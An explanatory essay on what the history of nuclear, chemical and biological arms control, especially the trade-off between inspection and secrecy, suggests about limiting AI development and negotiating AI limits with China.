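# What past arms control suggests about limiting AI, and how far diplomacy with China can go

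## Arms control, dual-use technology and the comparison with AI

Arms control is agreement between rivals to limit the development, testing, possession, deployment or use of weapons. Governments first attempted it for nuclear weapons in 1946, when the United States offered to hand its atomic bombs to a United Nations authority and the Soviet Union refused. Over the following decades they signed treaties on nuclear testing, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, some of which have since collapsed. Now that the United States and China compete over artificial intelligence (AI), scholars, officials and heads of AI companies cite this record as either a model or a warning.

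Disarmament means getting rid of a weapon, whereas arms control often leaves both sides heavily armed. New START, the last treaty between Washington and Moscow on long-range nuclear forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. Non-proliferation means keeping a weapon, or the technology behind it, from states that do not yet have it. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre treat non-proliferation as one branch of arms control. They also count informal and even tacit restraint as arms control, such as the American and Soviet reluctance to deploy anti-satellite weapons. On their reading of the history, it mattered little whether a limit was legally binding, and much more whether each side feared that the other would answer a violation in kind.

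An export control is a national rule that requires permission to sell listed goods or technology abroad. A government can impose one without a partner and can aim it at a rival, as the United States did in October 2022 when it restricted sales of AI chips to China. A confidence-building measure, such as a hotline or an advance notification, lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting anyone's capability. New START, the last arms-control treaty with binding caps on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. That same day the two countries agreed to restore a confidence-building measure, high-level talks between their militaries, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

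Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Satellites and other intelligence are sometimes enough. Other treaties provide for on-site inspection, in which foreign or international inspectors visit a declared or suspected site. New START provided for 18 such inspections a year and for data exchanges twice a year, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* Verification guards against breakout, in which a state leaves or violates an agreement and gains an advantage before others can respond. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports a closely related worry from Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators of New START. She told senators that if Washington let the caps go and began adding warheads, Russia could quickly get ahead by loading more of its own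 onto missiles.

In bargaining, leverage is the ability to make the other side worse off if it refuses a deal or better off if it agrees. A state negotiates from a position of strength when it has, or is visibly building, an advantage that the other side wants limited. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, sought both in February 2026 when he reminded diplomats in Geneva that the United States had nuclear capacity it had not yet deployed.

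### The main agreements

Nine agreements matter most for the comparison with AI.

| Agreement | Date of signature | What it limits | How parties check it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 1963 | Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Each side's own monitoring | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons to more states | International inspectors | In force since 1970 |
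| Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons | No independent inspection body | In force, with 189 states |
| SALT I | 1972 | Growth in numbers of missile launchers | Each side's own intelligence | No longer in force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | Defences against missiles | Each side's own intelligence | No longer in force |
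| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1987 | Bans intermediate-range missiles | On-site inspections | United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START | 1991 | Cuts long-range nuclear forces | On-site inspections and data exchanges | No longer in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1993 | Development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons | International inspectors | In force |
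| New START | 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers a side | On-site inspections, which stopped in 2020, and data exchanges | Expired 5 February 2026 |

The treaties that capped or cut American and Russian missile forces have all ended. The surviving agreements are bans and pledges shared by many states, and some of these are weak. In May 2026, the parties to the NPT failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) attributes the failure largely to a sentence about Iran. Experts cited in *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (Geo News, 2026) say the treaty survives but has lost legitimacy. The biological weapons ban still has no independent body to check compliance, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons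 Ban* (Prior, 2026).

No replacement for New START is in sight. Russia's foreign minister said in February that Moscow would keep to the old limits as long as Washington did, but no treaty requires this and there are no inspections to verify it. In November the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and affirmed that nuclear war must never be fought. They announced no arms-control negotiations, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Nuclear arms control is therefore at a low point as people propose it as a model for AI.

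### Dual-use technology, compute and frontier models

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. A fermenter can make vaccine or a biological agent, a chemical precursor can go into pesticide or nerve gas, and an AI chip can serve a hospital or an army. Governments have usually limited the weapon and left the technology alone. Between 1868 and 1936 the European powers signed agreements on exploding bullets, poison gas, aircraft, submarines and warships, and Lamberth and Scharre point out that none tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine. They describe AI as a similarly general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to any single weapon.

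Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, usually measured in operations or chips. Training, the stage at which a model learns from data, takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks. Using the finished model for a single task takes far less compute. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute behind leading models grew about ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022. They see chips as a possible point of control because chips are physical goods and a state that wanted to cheat would need a great many of them, so even imperfect restrictions could be effective. Chip controls are weaker after training, because once someone leaks or publishes a finished model, as happened with Meta's LLaMA, others can run it on modest hardware. Better algorithms also make any fixed limit on compute less effective over time. The compute needed for a given score on a standard image-recognition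 test halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2021.

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level that exists at the time. Some researchers also include danger in the definition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), for example, adopts a definition of frontier AI as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. A treaty would have to choose between the two definitions, because a model that was at the frontier two years ago may be ordinary now but just as dangerous. A rule about "the frontier" would also cover different systems each time someone trained a better one, whereas a ceiling of 1,550 warheads stays the same from year to year.

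### Why people compare AI with nuclear weapons

The best-known case for the comparison is *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard. They observe that the United States and the Soviet Union found shared interests while each was still trying to defeat the other. The two countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere because both feared radioactive fallout, and they built the non-proliferation regime because both feared that more states would get the bomb. Kissinger and Allison argue that AI could also do catastrophic harm, and that in 2023 only the United States and China had the talent, institutions and computing capacity to train the most advanced models. Agreement is easier between two countries than among many, but they called this a narrow window because the technology would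 spread.

The argument depends on both rivals recognising a danger and on a small number of parties being able to do something about it, not on AI resembling a bomb. The first condition is much more doubtful for AI than the second, because no event involving AI has yet persuaded governments of the danger in the way that Hiroshima did. Several of the scholars Hatz reviews make this point.

Other writers compare nuclear technology and AI because both grew out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, and offer a strategic advantage to whoever leads. These similarities have led to proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, or for a government programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Political leaders also like the comparison, though often for the wrong reasons. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear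 Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that Vladimir Putin has likened Russia's AI industry to the Soviet nuclear programme of the 1940s, and warns that such talk intensifies the competition. Most scholars in Hatz's review decline to call AI development as a whole an arms race, because so much of it has nothing to do with weapons, but they accept that an arms race in military AI is possible.

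### Where the comparison strains

Kissinger and Allison named three differences themselves.

Private companies are building AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons. These companies compete hard with one another, and Kissinger and Allison expect them to give national interests too little weight. McNamara adds that military technology spread into the civilian economy during the Cold War, but the US military now depends on civilian invention. This makes it harder for a government to promise restraint, since it would be promising on behalf of firms it does not run. It could still make such a promise, because governments can restrict companies when they want to. The American chip controls of 2022, for example, bound private manufacturers, including some outside the United States. AI is also more like chemical weapons than nuclear weapons in this respect, since the ingredients of chemical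 weapons come largely from private industry.

AI is also digital, and software is hard to see and easy to change. Nuclear weapons require uranium enrichment plants and other large facilities, and inspectors can count the finished weapons. Lamberth and Scharre observe that a state could pass an inspection and then update its software after the inspectors left, which it could not do with a missile silo. This is the most serious of the three objections, because agreed limits have usually depended on each side being able to check the other. The standard reply is that inspectors could count hardware instead. Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, argues that checks on chips could reduce verification to a scale that nuclear inspectors have managed before. Even sympathetic writers concede that the parallel between compute and uranium is loose. Chips give off no radiation to detect, and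 nuclear weapons have no equivalent to publishing a trained model for anyone to copy.

The last difference is speed. Arms control took decades to develop, and Kissinger and Allison thought AI was moving too quickly for lengthy negotiation. In 2023 they cited experts who expected machines to begin setting their own objectives within about five years. But rules written early can misjudge the technology. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas released from projectiles. Germany's first large chlorine attack, at Ypres, released the gas from canisters and so did not violate the wording of the ban. Other early bans are better precedents. States banned blinding lasers, and nuclear weapons in space, before any army had come to rely on them, and Lamberth and Scharre think this made agreement easier. The speed of AI is therefore a reason to negotiate soon and to expect that the first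 text will need revision.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concludes that the comparison is still useful despite these differences. Her central finding is that researchers mostly use the analogy in ways that do not require the two technologies to be alike. Some borrow concepts. One group, for example, adapted mutual assured destruction, in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return, into a theory of rivals who could sabotage each other's AI projects. Others draw warnings, most often from the American plan of 1946, which some of them say the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to lock in American dominance. And some argue that bold proposals for AI deserve a hearing because serious people once considered very ambitious schemes for nuclear technology.

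This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives little support to any particular treaty. Hatz included only works that set out to learn from the nuclear case, and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with that history, so the collection leans towards people who already thought the history worth studying. Hatz sorts the works into four areas: the early years of a new technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The most optimistic conclusions come from the last group, which looks largely at how regulators oversee power stations, aircraft and medicines. But a national regulator has no power to close an unsafe reactor in a rival country.

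### What an AI agreement might limit

After the Shenzhen summit, Donald Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. "Guardrails" could refer to at least three different undertakings.

An agreement might limit military uses of AI. Lamberth and Scharre consider a ban on all military AI as unworkable as a nineteenth-century ban on industry would have been, but they think narrower rules are possible. States could prohibit all armed drones below a certain size, whatever their software, or agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels. Such rules concern things that others can observe. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear command would be at least as valuable but much harder to confirm from outside. Maas, in *How Viable Is International Arms Control for Military Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), expects many military AI systems to remain prone to "normal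 accidents", failures that arise from a system's complexity even when everyone follows the rules, so he regards assurances of "meaningful human control" as largely inadequate.

A second possible aim is to prevent dangerous misuse, such as a criminal or terrorist group using a model to prepare a cyber, chemical or biological attack. Here the two governments face a common opponent. The nuclear precedent is cooperation on arsenal security. Each superpower had reason to worry about thieves and rogue officers on the other's territory, and Kissinger and Allison recount that the two discussed their protective practices for that reason. An AI agreement might cover safety tests before release or the protection of models against theft. Neither side would have to give up a capability it wanted for itself, so this is the easiest of the three aims to imagine pursuing together. Secrecy could still prevent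 an agreement. Ding, another researcher in Hatz's review, found that cooperation on the more complex nuclear safety technologies required a high degree of trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

The most demanding agreement would limit the development of frontier models, for instance by capping the compute in a training run or by halting the largest runs. Kissinger and Allison dismissed the proposals circulating in 2023 for a pause, abolition or a global controlling body. They wrote that no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. If that is right, it counts against abolition and unilateral pauses, but much less against a shared ceiling, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted ceilings on missile launchers while keeping thousands of warheads each.

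A deal on one of these objects can leave the others unrestricted. For example, the two countries could keep AI out of every nuclear launch decision and still race to train larger models. Misuse and development are the hardest to separate. Lamberth and Scharre describe the most capable general models as inherently dual-use, because the same system that writes code and answers questions can also help an attacker. Governments that began by trying to prevent misuse might therefore have to decide which models companies could train.

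## What makes a limit worth signing, and the price of inspection

Each government has to prefer signing an agreement to going without one, but their reasons can differ. One may fear war while another mainly wants to stop a rival's best weapon. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) sorts the aims of arms control into disarmament, stability and advantage, and describes how Richard Nixon's administration combined several of them when it negotiated the ABM Treaty of 1972.

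On this view, arms control treaties should be common. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, or 2.2% of its output, and much of this spending cancels out because one rival's new missiles offset the other's. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals do not simply agree to the outcome their arms race would produce and save the money. They think the usual answer, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, explains too little, because a government could reassure its rival by opening its bases and factories to the rival's inspectors. With enough access, the inspectors would catch cheating quickly, and neither side would need to trust the other.

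Governments rarely offer that much access because, Coe and Vaynman argue, inspectors learn too much. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Inspection therefore has to make cheating visible enough to deter the inspected state without giving the inspecting state a military advantage worth exploiting. Coe and Vaynman call this tension the transparency-security trade-off. Sometimes no level of access does both, and the rivals go on arming even though a deal would have left each of them better off.

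### How the trade-off works

Coe and Vaynman set out the argument as a bargaining game between one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. In each round the monitoring state can take some costly action, such as an invasion, sanctions or a build-up of its own, or it can offer a division of whatever the two states are disputing. The arming state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. It then decides whether to invest secretly in arms, which costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If the investment fails, the monitoring state notices the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present. If it does, the deal ends and both states return to the arms race or war they were trying to avoid.

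In a "closed" deal the monitoring state relies on its own spies and satellites. Such a deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming and conflict, and δ discounts the future. W is the arming state's expected payoff once it has its new weapons, and V is its expected payoff if the other side catches it first. The left side of the condition is the reward a cheat stands to lose, weighted by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the cheat's expected gain minus the cost of trying. Good intelligence makes the condition easier to meet. It is harder to meet when a state can build the weapon fast or when the weapon would transform the balance of power.

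In an "open" deal, the arming state admits inspectors, which raises τ. But the monitoring state must also not be tempted to use what its inspectors learn to attack or to build up its own forces, and a promise to resist that temptation is not enough. Deterring cheating requires a minimum level of access, security sets a maximum, and a deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

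The most surprising result is that a deal always exists if inspectors learn about compliance and nothing else, however fast the arming state could build its weapon and however slowly its rival could respond. Under perfect monitoring, the rival would detect cheating at once and respond as effectively as it would have without a treaty, so it would lose nothing by signing. On this account, the obstacle is the other secrets that inspection exposes, and distrust alone would not prevent a deal.

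That strong conclusion depends on both sides wanting a bargain. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, accepts that espionage is a problem but argues that we must first ask why adversaries negotiate at all. Some leaders have believed they could win an arms race. Coe and Vaynman reply that such leaders should still prefer to gain their superiority while spending as little as possible. The reply works only if the rival will concede in negotiations what it expects to lose in the race, and a government that still hopes to catch up has little reason to do so.

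The severity of the trade-off depends on two things. One is what the agreement limits. If a weapon is small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, inspectors must visit more places and look more closely. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, with a ban on assembling it into weapons. Production requires large plants, of which there are few, while assembly could take place at any of many military bases under cover of ordinary explosives testing. A total ban also needs closer inspection than a ceiling of a hundred warheads, since a few hidden bombs matter far more when the other side has none.

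The other factor is what else inspectors might see near the things they must check. A closed state whose army runs the plants and also protects the regime gives away far more by opening them than a country with a free press and privately run plants does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI and concludes that controlling AI in general would probably fail, but that controlling only superintelligence might be feasible because its development would look different from most civilian work.

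### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three rivalries. Their most vivid example is Iraq between the Gulf War of 1991 and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but the United States could not confirm this from outside. Iraq had hidden the extent of its nuclear programme before the Gulf War, and much of its biological programme came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding it.

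But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the Special Security Office guarded his life. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss how the inspectors' latest demands endangered the regime. Most of Iraq's obstruction took place at these sites, and senior American officials took it as proof of hidden weapons.

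The recordings are unusually good evidence of motive. They do not establish Coe and Vaynman's further claim that, without the trade-off, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse the most intrusive inspections and the two countries would have avoided war. Coe and Vaynman also report that Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, which gave it a second reason to dislike permanent inspectors.

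Between the world wars, the great powers agreed on limits for large warships but not for armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one, so the naval treaties of Washington and London had no inspections. A country could quickly turn aircraft factories and conscripts to military use, so France insisted on inspection before it would accept limits on them. Few doubted that inspection could work, since the Allies had supervised German disarmament after 1919 and both Britain and France thought the supervision effective.

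Britain refused inspections at home because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard". If inspections had exposed the shortage, France would have doubted Britain's promise in the Locarno treaty to defend France against Germany. The United States similarly worried about what Japan might learn of American defences in the Philippines.

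Coe and Vaynman cite Cold War documents in which officials described the dilemma in almost the same terms. In 1951, CIA analysts concluded that freer inspection would leave Moscow less room for concealment but put more American secrets at risk. They then tried to work out which side would learn more. In talks on a nuclear test ban, Soviet negotiators called mandatory inspections espionage, and the 1963 treaty did not cover underground tests because the two sides could not agree on how to check them. Moscow did accept inspections in Antarctica in 1959, where inspectors would be nowhere near its bases, so ideology does not explain its refusals elsewhere.

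Public positions in these talks are poor evidence on their own. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman note that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, knowing that Moscow would refuse and take the blame. They also note that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the cases, which Coe and Vaynman picked, and not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The history supports the more modest claim that fear of exposure repeatedly blocked or narrowed agreements among very different rivals.

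### A worked example

A simpler calculation shows how the pieces fit together. It is an illustration and not Coe and Vaynman's model. Suppose that keeping a limit is worth B to a state, compared with having no agreement. Undetected cheating is worth G, detected cheating costs L, and inspectors detect cheating with probability p. A cheat then gets G with probability 1 − p and loses L with probability p. The state complies if

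B ≥ (1 − p)G − pL, or equivalently p ≥ (G − B)/(G + L)

Suppose also that the state loses 5p from the secrets that inspection exposes, so more thorough inspection means a larger loss. The loss is the same whether the state complies or cheats, so it doesn't affect that choice. But the state will join only if 5p is no more than B.

| Case | B | G | L | p needed | Exposure cost (5p) | Is there a deal? |
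|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 10 | 4 | 0.50 | 2.5 | Yes |
| No punishment for cheating | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0.70 | 3.5 | No |
| More valuable agreement | 5 | 10 | 4 | 0.36 | 1.8 | Yes |
| Bigger prize for cheating | 3 | 15 | 4 | 0.63 | 3.2 | No |

Removing the punishment for cheating destroys the deal, even if the weapon and the inspectors' methods stay the same. Without a penalty, inspectors have to catch cheating more often, and the extra inspection reveals so much that the agreement is no longer worth signing. Raising B, the value a state places on the agreement, helps because the state then needs less inspection and will also tolerate more.

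Each condition that people cite for successful arms control changes at least one of these terms. A danger that both sides fear raises B, and may lower G if the cheater would also be exposed to it. Bargaining strength raises B too, because B is measured against having no agreement, which is worse when a rival is visibly building weapons. Credible consequences raise L, but only if the other side is really willing to impose them.

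Dual-use technology mostly affects the price of inspection. When weapons work looks like civilian work, inspectors must see more to reach the same p, so the multiplier rises above 5. The deal in the first row holds until the multiplier passes 6, and the deal in the third row holds until it passes 14. A large civilian industry can also raise G by letting a cheater arm quickly.

Satellites and spies can save a deal by supplying part of p without anyone's permission. If they provided 0.3 of the 0.7 required in the second row, inspectors would have to supply only 0.4, the exposure cost would fall to 2, and the state would join. Real governments cannot put numbers on any of this, and the two sides may value the same agreement very differently.

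### Watching from above: SALT

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' missiles, bombers and missile defences at their existing levels, with extensive inspections on each other's territory. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials were privately relieved to avoid them too, because inspectors checking re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might have learned how American warheads got past defences. But the officials also concluded that they could not confirm Soviet compliance without inspections, which left no deal that either side could accept.

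SALT I succeeded in 1972 without inspections. Reconnaissance satellites had improved enough that the United States thought it could count what it needed to from orbit. The satellites could reliably detect missile silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers. Each side could therefore improve the missiles in its silos without violating the agreement.

Better satellites were probably not the only reason for the change. Moscow had also objected to the 1964 freeze because it would have locked the Soviet Union into having fewer weapons, and by the 1970s the two arsenals were much closer in size. In the example's terms, p had become easier to achieve and B had risen for Moscow, and comparing 1964 with 1972 cannot separate the two effects.

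### Inspectors at the gate: the INF Treaty

Satellites alone could not verify limits on the intermediate-range missiles that the superpowers discussed in the 1980s, because the missiles were small and their launchers could move at night. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place, and Moscow refused. As a treaty became more likely, American officials began to worry about Soviet inspectors entering U.S. stealth and radar plants. Some nicknamed the idea the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors visit a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended having no on-site inspections at all.

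American technicians then designed inspections that would answer a narrow question and reveal little else. The Soviet leadership changed its mind for other reasons. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 on conventional forces, the head of the General Staff objected that inspectors would see how weak and disorganised Soviet divisions in Europe were. His fear was much like the Admiralty's in the 1930s, but the political leaders outvoted him. They had concluded that inspectors would embarrass the generals without endangering the country. The price of exposure is partly a matter of judgement, then, and new leaders can revise it without new equipment. (NATO's missile deployments had also given Moscow a reason to want a treaty.)

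The U.S. Department of State's *INF Treaty*, an annotated copy of the 1987 treaty, describes how the parties first exchanged data on the number, location and technical features of every missile and launcher, then updated the data every six months. Inspectors confirmed the initial figures, watched the destruction of missiles and checked that closed bases stayed closed. For the first three years, each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year at declared sites, and both used their full quota.

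The hardest problem was a factory at Votkinsk, about 1,000 kilometres north-east of Moscow. Workers there had assembled the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and were still assembling the SS-25, a longer-range missile that it allowed. The two had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters, and their second stages differed in length by 20 centimetres. The solution was portal monitoring, in which inspectors live outside a factory and check what leaves it. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes how up to 30 Americans watched the gates at all hours and patrolled the perimeter. They could weigh, measure and image any railcar big enough to hold a banned missile, but they could not go into the plant. Eight times a year they could choose a missile and have its canister opened. Soviet inspectors kept a similar watch on a rocket-motor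 plant at Magna, Utah.

The United States worried that the Soviet army might hide an SS-20 missile inside an SS-25 canister, so inspectors at missile bases measured the neutrons reaching the outside of the canisters. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, which gave them different neutron patterns. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* explains the procedure. An American team took benchmark readings from both types at Soviet bases in 1989, and Soviet escorts confirmed them. On later visits, inspectors compared each canister with the benchmark. If the readings differed by more than 50%, the Soviet side had to open the canister. Even when every reading was normal, the inspectors could pick one canister at random and look inside.

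These methods limited what the inspected country had to reveal by collecting as little information as possible. The neutron detector let inspectors check the number of warheads without revealing their design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) treats it as a model of physical verification that AI still lacks. Opening canisters at random further deterred cheating with very little extra access, since a cheat could not know which canister the inspectors would choose.

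Inspection still caused quarrels. In March 1990 Soviet officials at Votkinsk refused to let a railcar pass through CargoScan, the American X-ray imager at the gate, because they had not accepted its operating procedures. The car sat under American observation for more than a week before Soviet officials removed it and sent two more missiles out without imaging. Washington protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts from both countries spent five days at the plant revising the procedures. The Federation of American Scientists records that the imager was working by the end of the month. Throughout the dispute, the Americans could fall back on measuring the railcars by hand and asking to see inside a canister.

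By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The right to inspect expired in 2001, more than a decade before the United States first publicly accused Russia of a violation. The inspectors' record is therefore little evidence of how the treaty would have fared had they stayed.

### START

Washington and Moscow tried intrusive inspection on intermediate-range missiles before they applied it to the long-range missiles on which their security depended. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds the same progression elsewhere, as each of the strongest nuclear inspection systems followed a weaker one. Early inspections let officials learn, with less at stake, how much they were really giving away.

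START, signed in 1991, combined data exchanges and satellites with routine visits, short-notice visits to suspicious sites and permanent monitoring at certain plants. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. According to Sandia Lab News, inspectors under START and later New START put neutron detectors to a new use, confirming that objects declared non-nuclear really were. A joint commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts met in private to settle disputes. It decided by consensus, so it could clear up misunderstandings but not overrule either government.

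New START kept visits and data exchanges but dropped permanent monitoring at missile factories. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that this was because of expense and greater trust between the United States and Russia. That trust did not last, and when Russia stopped admitting inspectors, there were no permanent monitors at the factories either.

Baker's review of the wider record is encouraging. He looked at the strongest widely used verification system in each of three fields: non-proliferation, American-Russian arms limits and nuclear test bans. He found no known major failure, and the systems had detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Weaker systems did fail. International nuclear inspectors once concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Using secret sites, Iraq came close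 to building a bomb before 1991, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system. However, a violation that nobody discovered would not appear in Baker's record. There were also few known attempts, perhaps because good inspection deterred them or because few states wanted to cheat.

### Chemical weapons: a ban by purpose

The missile treaties limited objects with no civilian use, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 had to cover chemicals that industry also uses. A list of forbidden substances would have closed ordinary factories or missed newly invented poisons. The convention therefore bans by purpose, allowing members to handle toxic chemicals for peaceful ends such as medicine and research, but not for weapons. This avoids the kind of loophole that Germany used at Ypres. It also makes inspection harder, because the same drum of chemicals can be legal in one building and illegal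 in the next. Inspectors have to judge whether quantities, equipment and records fit the stated purpose.

Wasil and colleagues describe how the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, works. Governments declare their stockpiles and production facilities, and inspectors oversee their destruction and routinely check for banned production. The OPCW also helps members with the peaceful uses of chemistry, which makes membership worth more and so raises B.

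Verifying that a state destroyed its declared stockpile cannot prove that it declared all its weapons, a gap that mattered greatly in Syria. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection. Inspectors can start within 12 hours of giving notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse.

This is close to the access the United States had decided it could not accept for missiles, and officials in Washington argued over it for the same reason. In 1984 the Office of the Secretary of Defense supported unimpeded inspection of all military and government-owned sites. The intelligence agencies, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department objected. They did not want a treaty that would let Soviet inspectors into sensitive sites unrelated to chemical weapons whenever Moscow complained. The Soviet Union accepted inspections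 in principle but wanted them to be voluntary, and moved towards accepting mandatory ones only from the mid-1980s. Coe and Vaynman take the American dispute as evidence that Washington faced the trade-off too, even though it spent most of the Cold War demanding more inspection than Moscow would allow.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that an international inspectorate can ease the trade-off, because it can report whether a state is complying and keep everything else it learns confidential. The OPCW is one such body. Both sides must trust that the inspectors are impartial and that no intelligence service has infiltrated the team, and the UN inspectors in Iraq lost that trust.

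### How often agreements have oversight

Most arms control treaties lack serious inspection. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 into four groups. In the strictest, an independent body can check what states report. In the next, states report on themselves and nobody checks. A third group provides only for consultation when someone has a concern. The last and largest group, with nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight. Wan and colleagues also count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

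These figures are a rough first count from a research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026, in which about 60 professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with an existing database for two days. The count gives a minor agreement the same weight as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so 40% of agreements does not mean 40% of weapons. The classification may also be imprecise in places. Wan and colleagues include SALT among the achievements of independent inspection, although the parties to SALT I relied on their own satellites.

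Wan and colleagues call the absence of oversight a fragile political choice. That is surely right for some agreements, but a treaty without an inspection clause may still be easy to check. The naval treaties between the wars had no inspectors because everyone could see the shipyards, and they held back the building of large warships for more than a decade. Adding inspectors would have made the treaties look stronger on paper and might have kept Britain from signing. Counting written provisions therefore can't show whether an agreement without inspectors needed them.

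Wan and colleagues also conclude that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable. The INF Treaty fits the point about vulnerability well, but the need for trust is doubtful. The Americans at Votkinsk weighed railcars and opened canisters because they did not trust the Soviet declarations.

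## Dual-use technology and the failure to police the biological weapons ban

A tank of dangerous bacteria in a vaccine plant may be legal, and so may a drum of toxic chemicals. Dual-use technology can still be limited. Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, and governments have limited warships, aircraft and rockets. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe ask which features of a technology get in the way of an agreement.

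### Which kinds of dual use cause trouble

The first variable is distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses. A battleship's guns and armour set it apart from a cargo ship. Other technologies look the same in both roles, are made on the same production lines, or can be converted so quickly that a rival would notice too late.

The second variable is integration, the range of uses a technology has in the armed forces and the civilian economy. It determines how much an inspector will see beyond the banned weapons. Someone checking a factory for banned armed drones could also learn how the country makes its permitted drones, which buildings to bomb in a war, and how its companies design their power systems. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately and assume that governments guard military secrets more closely than commercial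 ones.

In terms of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, distinguishability affects the minimum access a deal requires, and integration affects the maximum a government will allow. All else being equal, Vaynman and Volpe expect the following.

| | Uses easy to tell apart | Uses hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects (long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites) | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection of a narrow set of activities (nuclear and chemical technology) |
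| Many uses | Agreement possible if states rely on their own intelligence or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) | "Dead zone", where agreements fail (cyber weapons, space technology since 1970, drones since 2006, biology since 1953) |

The best evidence for the theory comes from technologies that moved from one of its categories to another. In 1962 American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme and missile force shared boosters and launch sites, so a freeze on missiles would have required inspecting both. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and launched from well-known pads. Better satellites and more equal arsenals helped make SALT I possible, but so did this separation, which made it easier to tell missiles from space rockets by satellite.

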